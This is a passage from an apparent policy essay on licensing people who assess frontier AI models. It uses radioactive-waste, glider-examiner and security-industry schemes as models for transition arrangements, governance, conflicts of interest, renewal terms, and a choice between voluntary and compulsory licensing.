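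Fifty-three people would be hard to find. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), relaying an interview in Business Insider, reports that METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

Eighteen licence holders is a more realistic number. The middle estimate implies 96 assessments a year. If each assessment included one trainee, and each trainee needed four assessments, 24 people could complete their logbooks each year. Under the low estimate, only five could. Developers would have to admit the trainees, and might reasonably object to showing their secrets to people who are still learning. Brundage and colleagues recommend recruiting graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

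### Who assesses the first assessors

A new licensing scheme has no licensed people to supervise and examine its first candidates. British environmental regulators had this problem when they created a scheme for radioactive waste advisers, who advise employers on storing and disposing of the waste. People had done this job for years without a formal check of their competence.

The regulators consulted on 20 proposals, received 51 responses and published a list of required competences in May 2011 (Englefield, Wright and colleagues, *Stakeholder Engagement*). In July they began accepting applications for "grandfather rights", which temporarily recognised people already in the profession. By the following January they had issued more than 250 certificates and built up a backlog, according to *RWA Update* (2012), a newsletter from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA).

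RPA2000 began ordinary assessments on 1 January 2013, and grandfather rights expired on 30 June 2016. SEPA's *Radioactive Waste Adviser Update* (2014) explains that, to avoid a rush at the end, RPA2000 guaranteed a decision in time only to people who applied by the end of 2014. The regulators let existing practitioners keep working while they moved to the new standard, and everyone knew in advance when the temporary recognition would end.

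A licensing scheme for frontier AI assessors could copy the fixed end date but not the five-year transition, because assessment methods might change several times in that period. A founding group of about 20 people from at least five organisations could hold temporary licences for a year, then take the full examination.

The planted flaws make it easier to examine the founders. Whoever writes a dossier knows which flaws it contains, so the marker does not need to be a better assessor than the candidate. The founders could write dossiers for one another, provided nobody was examined on one written by a colleague from the same organisation. Experienced assessors from other industries could conduct the interviews. They could judge whether a candidate had a reason for closing a question, though not whether a biology test was too easy.

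Some organisations would probably ask for approval of the whole firm instead of individual assessors. SEPA's *Radioactive Waste Adviser Update* (2016) records that nuclear operators, including Sellafield and EDF, obtained approval for corporate arrangements in place of individual advisers. Corporate approval suits operators that inspectors already visit routinely. No regulator routinely inspects METR or Apollo Research, so the case for licensing the person who signs their conclusions is stronger.

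### Who should issue the licence

In the radioactive waste scheme, the profession assesses people and the regulators decide who may assess them. An approval board with members from each environment agency and from industry can cancel an assessing body's approval, according to SEPA's *RWA guidance requirements for assessing bodies*. Each assessing body must have procedures for handling appeals and complaints and for withdrawing certificates.

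Brundage and colleagues suggest a more ambitious nonprofit for AI auditing, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would inspect auditors, revoke their credentials and set standards, which governments would have to approve. It could also pay more than the civil service. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a bill there takes a similar approach to membership, with a commission on standards for AI auditors that has seats for civil society, workers, the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board. Outside members could stop insiders from writing rules that suit themselves, but few would have the expertise to judge an examination paper.

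An independent licensing body would be expensive for so few assessors. If it cost $1 million a year and had 18 licence holders, each would have to pay about $56,000. An existing professional institution could run the scheme for much less, with a regulator approving it and outsiders on its board. That seems the better way to start. The institution should not also sell the training course, because it would then have a reason to pass its own students.

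### Former employees and confidential cases

Many of the best candidates will have worked for AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Excluding developers' former employees would waste much of that expertise.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. If it applied only to developers a person had worked for or audited, it would rule out few assessors for any one developer. Suppose 60% of assessors had recently worked for one of five developers, spread evenly among them. Each developer would then be off limits to only 12% of assessors.

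A developer may not want a rival's former employee to read its research. An assessor who still owns shares in one company could gain from a bad report on another, so assessors should hold no shares in any frontier developer. A waiting period between assessing a developer and working for it matters at least as much as one before the assessment, since an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

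Candidates also need realistic cases to practise on, but the most realistic ones are secret. The scheme could ask developers for dossiers on models they have withdrawn, or let candidates practise on the developer's own computers. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest the second arrangement for outsiders who design tests. They also argue that people overestimate the need for security clearance, because much of the work on biological tests concerns how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. A practice case could use a harmless laboratory task and still contain every flaw in the checklist.

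Another advantage of fictional cases is that no developer can complain about how examiners portray it. But if the cases appear online, AI models may learn the answers in training. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to train on auditors' tests without consent, and that auditors insert distinctive data that would later reveal whether a model was trained on them. The same precautions would protect examination dossiers used with AI tools.

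### When a licence should lapse

A fixed expiry date is the simplest basis for renewal, because everyone knows when a licence will expire and nobody can put off renewal when it is inconvenient. Under the *SFCL.460 FE(S) certificate* from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, people who examine glider pilots must renew every five years by taking a refresher course and, in the last two years of that period, showing that they can conduct a test properly. Observing the examiner at work is worth copying, because an assessor with up-to-date knowledge may still have picked up bad habits.

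A five-year term is too long for the technical part of this licence, because an assessor who passed in January could be using inadequate methods by December.

The general part of the licence, which covers argument, basic statistics and conduct, could last three years. The endorsement for a particular danger could last one year, or less if a panel declared that something important had changed. The panel might act when:

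- a new way of running tests raised scores that assessors had relied on
- the usual tests became too easy to show how capable a model was
- an assessment turned out to be wrong for a reason that other assessors might repeat

Licence holders would then have 60 days to pass a short case based on the change. They would keep the endorsement during that time, because otherwise a sudden advance in biology could leave developers without a licensed biology assessor when they most needed one. The panel could still be too slow, particularly if its members used the outdated method themselves, so the yearly deadline would apply whatever the panel decided.

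Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. A developer that improved its model's tools would then need a new assessment even if the assessor's licence was valid for several more months, and issuing the assessor a new licence would not make the old assessment valid again.

### Compulsory, voluntary or provisional

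The best argument for a compulsory licence is that a developer with something to hide gains the most from a weak assessor and would ignore a voluntary certificate. Illinois will require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But without a licence, the developer is the first to decide whether an auditor meets that condition.

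A compulsory licence could also stop assessments if too few people held one. The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem for organisations by giving the largest developers at least a year to hire a licensed organisation after the first one has room for clients. A law on individual licences could similarly delay its requirement until enough people held them.

A voluntary certificate is easier to correct than a mandatory one. If the examination tested the wrong things, developers could keep hiring good assessors who had not taken it. Researchers could also compare certified and uncertified assessors, which is impossible once everybody needs the certificate. According to ISO/IEC's own standard, certification is not justified in every situation. A public list would be a still lighter option. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* records a state bill, not yet law in March 2026, that would create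 an official enrolment scheme for AI auditors.

A provisional licence would let people learn on real cases while someone with a full licence took responsibility. The best argument for it is that there may be no other way to train enough assessors. British security companies with official approval can deploy some staff whose licences are pending. Under the *2025 update to the ACS self-assessment workbook* (2026), these staff are limited to 15% of the total, and a five-week limit applies. Neither figure would suit frontier AI, where 15% of a six-person team is less than one person and four supervised assessments might take a year. But firm limits are sensible, because Network Rail's exception for people with mentors allowed some testers to work without a licence for a long time. A provisional licence could last 18 months, with no renewal and no right to sign a conclusion.

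The scheme could begin with a voluntary certificate and provisional licences for trainees, then become compulsory for lead assessors if the certificate proved useful. The repeated assessments would provide some evidence of whether it did. Suppose certified assessors find 80% of the flaws that a second team can identify, and uncertified assessors find 60%. Researchers would need about 160 flaws, half from assessments by each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten repeated assessments a year, with five flaws in each, would supply enough in just over three years, or longer if flaws in the same assessment tend to be found or missed together. Illinois's first audits begin in 2028, so lawmakers who wanted a compulsory licence by then would have to decide before these results were available.
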